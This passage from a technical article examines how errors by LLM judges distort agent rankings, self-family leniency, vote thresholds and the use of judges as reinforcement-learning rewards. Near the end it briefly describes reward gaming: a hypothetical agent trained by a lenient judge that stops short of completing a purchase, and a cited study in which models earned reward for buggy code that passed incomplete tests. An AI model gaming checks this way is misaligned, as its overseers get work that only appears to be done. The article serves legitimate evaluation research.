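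The judge's average error rates can't explain the reversal on WebArena. If those rates had applied equally to both agents, GPT-4o would have scored about 51% and Qwen about 45%. The percentages correspond to 78 runs per agent. On average, the judge recognised 89% of successes on this benchmark. If it did so for each agent, it must have passed about 34% of Qwen's failed runs and 21% of GPT-4o's.

Human labels put the two agents only seven runs apart on WebArena, so the 78 tasks don't establish which agent is better in general. The labels do show that the judge and the checker ranked the agents in the wrong order on these runs.

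*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows when a ranking of agents is still correct despite a judge's errors. With pass or fail verdicts and enough runs, the order is right if the judge has the same error rates for every agent and is more likely to pass a successful run than a failed one. This requires no human labels, but the success rates calculated from the judge's verdicts may be far off.

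With three or more grades, a judge can reverse the ranking of two agents even if it applies the same rule to both. Suppose one agent earns a 3 on 60% of its runs and a 1 on the rest, for an average of 2.2, while another earns a 2 every time. If the judge grades 1s and 3s correctly but gives half of the 2s a 3, the averages become 2.2 and 2.5, and the second agent wrongly ranks higher. Vossler and colleagues suggest repeating the ranking under different assumptions about the judge's errors to see whether the order changes.

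### Which judges rank phone agents well

Wang and colleagues used their phone runs to test directly how well judges rank agents. They treated each combination of agent model and source benchmark as a separate agent, 24 in total, and compared each judge's ranking with the ranking from human labels. These are five of the 30 judges.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation with people | Average error in success rate |
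|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 87.6% | 96.3% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |
| AgentRewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6% | 91.7% | 0.97 | 4.0 points |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |
| A3 sub-goals, GPT-5-mini | 92.3% | 63.8% | 0.90 | 15.9 points |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |

SPA-Bench's method with Qwen ranked the agents quite well, even though it got their success rates badly wrong. The formula predicts this for a judge that is about equally lenient to every agent.

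Across the 30 judges, Wang and colleagues found that the faithfulness of a judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with its F1, 0.89 with accuracy, 0.87 with balanced accuracy, 0.74 with recall and 0.00 with precision. Balanced accuracy best predicted errors in the success rates themselves, narrowly ahead of accuracy.

The small differences among the top three measures mean little because their intervals overlap almost completely. The result for precision is more informative, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.30. In this set, the judges with the highest precision tended to get it by rejecting many successes, which harms a ranking when some agents lose more successes than others.

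Wang and colleagues measured the judges' quality and their rankings of agents on the same 931 runs, which may have made the correlations higher. The agents' true success rates ranged from 14% to 89%, partly because some source benchmarks are easier than others. Ranking several strong agents on one benchmark would be a harder test.

### Leniency towards a judge's own family

Judges that favoured agents built on their own model would also distort rankings. The GPT-5-mini judge was far more lenient toward failed phone runs by its own agent than by other agents, but judges built on other models were also more lenient toward that agent. To separate favouritism from failures that are hard to spot, Wang and colleagues subtracted the other judges' average gap in leniency from each judge's own.

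| Judge model | Excess leniency, plain judge | Excess leniency, all six methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +11.0 points (0.8 to 21.0) | +2.1 points (−3.4 to 7.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −3.2 points (−8.3 to 2.2) | −8.8 points (−11.6 to −5.8) |

Across all six methods, GPT-5-mini did not clearly favour its own agent, and Qwen judged its own agent more harshly. The plain judge's 11-point difference is based on 56 failed runs, and its interval barely excludes zero. The GPT-4o judge's errors on WebArena also disadvantaged the GPT-4o agent.

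This evidence covers only two model families, so it doesn't rule out favouritism in others. Vossler and colleagues avoid the problem by not letting a judge grade candidates from its own family. They can still recover a pass-or-fail ranking, but this requires at least two judges and four candidates, and each judge must treat all candidates outside its own family alike.

### Setting the number of votes

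Requiring more votes for a pass reduces false passes but increases false fails, as happened with Wang and colleagues' six phone methods on GPT-5-mini. The last two columns of the table give the results of applying the error rates at each threshold to two hypothetical agents.

| Votes needed for a pass | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate | Agent at 40% scores | Agent at 20% scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
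| 3 of 6 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 12% | 44% | 28% |
| 4 of 6 | 92.6% | 84.1% | 8% | 38% | 23% |
| 5 of 6 | 95.1% | 67.4% | 4% | 29% | 17% |

Requiring three votes preserves 16 points of the 20-point gap between the agents. Requiring five preserves only 13 but gives much cleaner training data. From 1,000 runs by the agent that succeeds 40% of the time, requiring three votes would keep about 373 successes and 70 failures, and requiring five would keep about 270 successes and 23 failures. If new runs are quick and inexpensive, losing 103 successes to remove 47 failures may be worthwhile.

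Some single judges also have an adjustable cut-off. A3's sub-goal method normally passes a run only if the agent reached every required state. Requiring only 80% of those states raised the method's accuracy with GPT-5-mini from 78.1% to 81.2%. Precision fell from 92.3% to 85.6%, while recall rose from 63.8% to 77.4%. Any such cut-off should be chosen using different runs from those used to report the judge's accuracy.

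### Judges as training rewards

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train UI-TARS-7B, a phone agent, on the easier tasks of AndroidWorld. In each training run, the reward came from either the benchmark's own checker or the plain judge running on one of three models. The agent attempted each task eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. The precision and recall below come from 205 AndroidWorld runs by other agents.

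| Source of reward | Precision | Recall | False-pass rate | J | Best success, easy tasks | Best success, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 98.6% | 87.2% | 1% | 0.86 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 86.9% | 93.6% | 9% | 0.85 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 93.7% | 75.6% | 3% | 0.72 | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 80.2% | 93.6% | 14% | 0.79 | 39.9% | 26.4% |

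The checker also graded the final test, so the agent trained on it had learned to meet the same criteria the test used. Wang and colleagues call that agent's result an upper bound, and the drop of 9 to 15 points on the easy tasks overstates the effect of judge errors alone.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges, at 88.8%, but the agent trained with GPT-5.2, the more precise judge, did 2.7 points better. This fits the view that false passes do more harm in training. However, the 2.7-point gap is between the best saved version of each agent, and by the end of training the two were tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks. The reported computing time also implies a single training run per reward, so repeating the experiment could change which agent does better.

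In theory, J also matters for training, because a successful attempt earns an average reward of r, a failed one earns f, and the difference, r − f, drives learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, explains that comparing each attempt with its group's average removes the part of the reward that false passes give to every attempt. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the learning process and finds that random errors mainly slow learning if r is larger than f, but cause the agent to learn the wrong behaviour if f is larger.

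J doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' results well, though. The checker and the GPT-5-mini judge have almost the same J, but the agents trained with them finished 9 points apart. Qwen has a higher J than GPT-5.2 but produced a slightly worse agent. Precision doesn't explain the results either, since GPT-5.2 is more precise than GPT-5-mini but did not produce a better agent. Four training runs are too few to identify the right measure, and the judges' error rates on other agents' runs may not match their error rates on the agent being trained.

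The theory's weak point is its assumption that errors are random. If the task is to buy a kettle and the judge passes every run that ends with one in the cart, its false-positive rate (f) for that behaviour is 100%, however low its overall rate is. Training then gives the agent no reason to finish the purchase.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found evidence of both patterns in a preregistered experiment that rewarded models for code that passed incomplete test suites. On average, false passes did not multiply during training, which is what the theory predicts when r is above f. But close to half of the reward given because of gaps in the tests went to programs with real bugs, and those programs were concentrated in certain tasks. A team that uses a judge as a reward should therefore check false passes task by task and keep labelling new transcripts as the agent changes.

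### Precision or balanced accuracy

Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because they wanted to keep failed runs out of training data. For that purpose, low recall only means the team has to collect more runs, unless the judge rejects whole kinds of success and the agent is never trained on them.

Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by balanced accuracy because they want to compare models. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the largest share of a real gap between two models' success rates. Precision, F1 and accuracy shift with the base rate. In 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked models best, against 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges had random error rates, and many were worse than guessing, so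 the choice of metric may matter less with realistic judges.

Collot and colleagues don't account for noise in the measured rates. In one of their examples, 20% of responses have the behaviour that two judges are looking for. The first judge catches 25% of these responses and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, while the second catches 20% and wrongly flags none. They prefer the first judge, which has a balanced accuracy of 61%, against 60% for the second. The first judge preserves slightly more of a gap between models, but its false alarms also make the measured rates vary more. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, detecting the same small difference takes about 25% fewer responses with the second judge.

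The best single measure of a judge for comparing agents is the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels, calculated at a true success rate similar to that of the agents. The square of this correlation also determines how many human labels PPI++ saves. Balanced accuracy is a good substitute when the true success rate is near half or unknown. The error in a published success rate depends on how far false passes and false fails cancel out, and correcting it requires both error rates.

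Readers can't work out all of these effects from a single figure. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a test of judges on agents that work with written skill instructions, reports precision, recall, F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy. Publishing the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each agent would be even more useful, because readers could also see whether the judge's error rates differ between agents.
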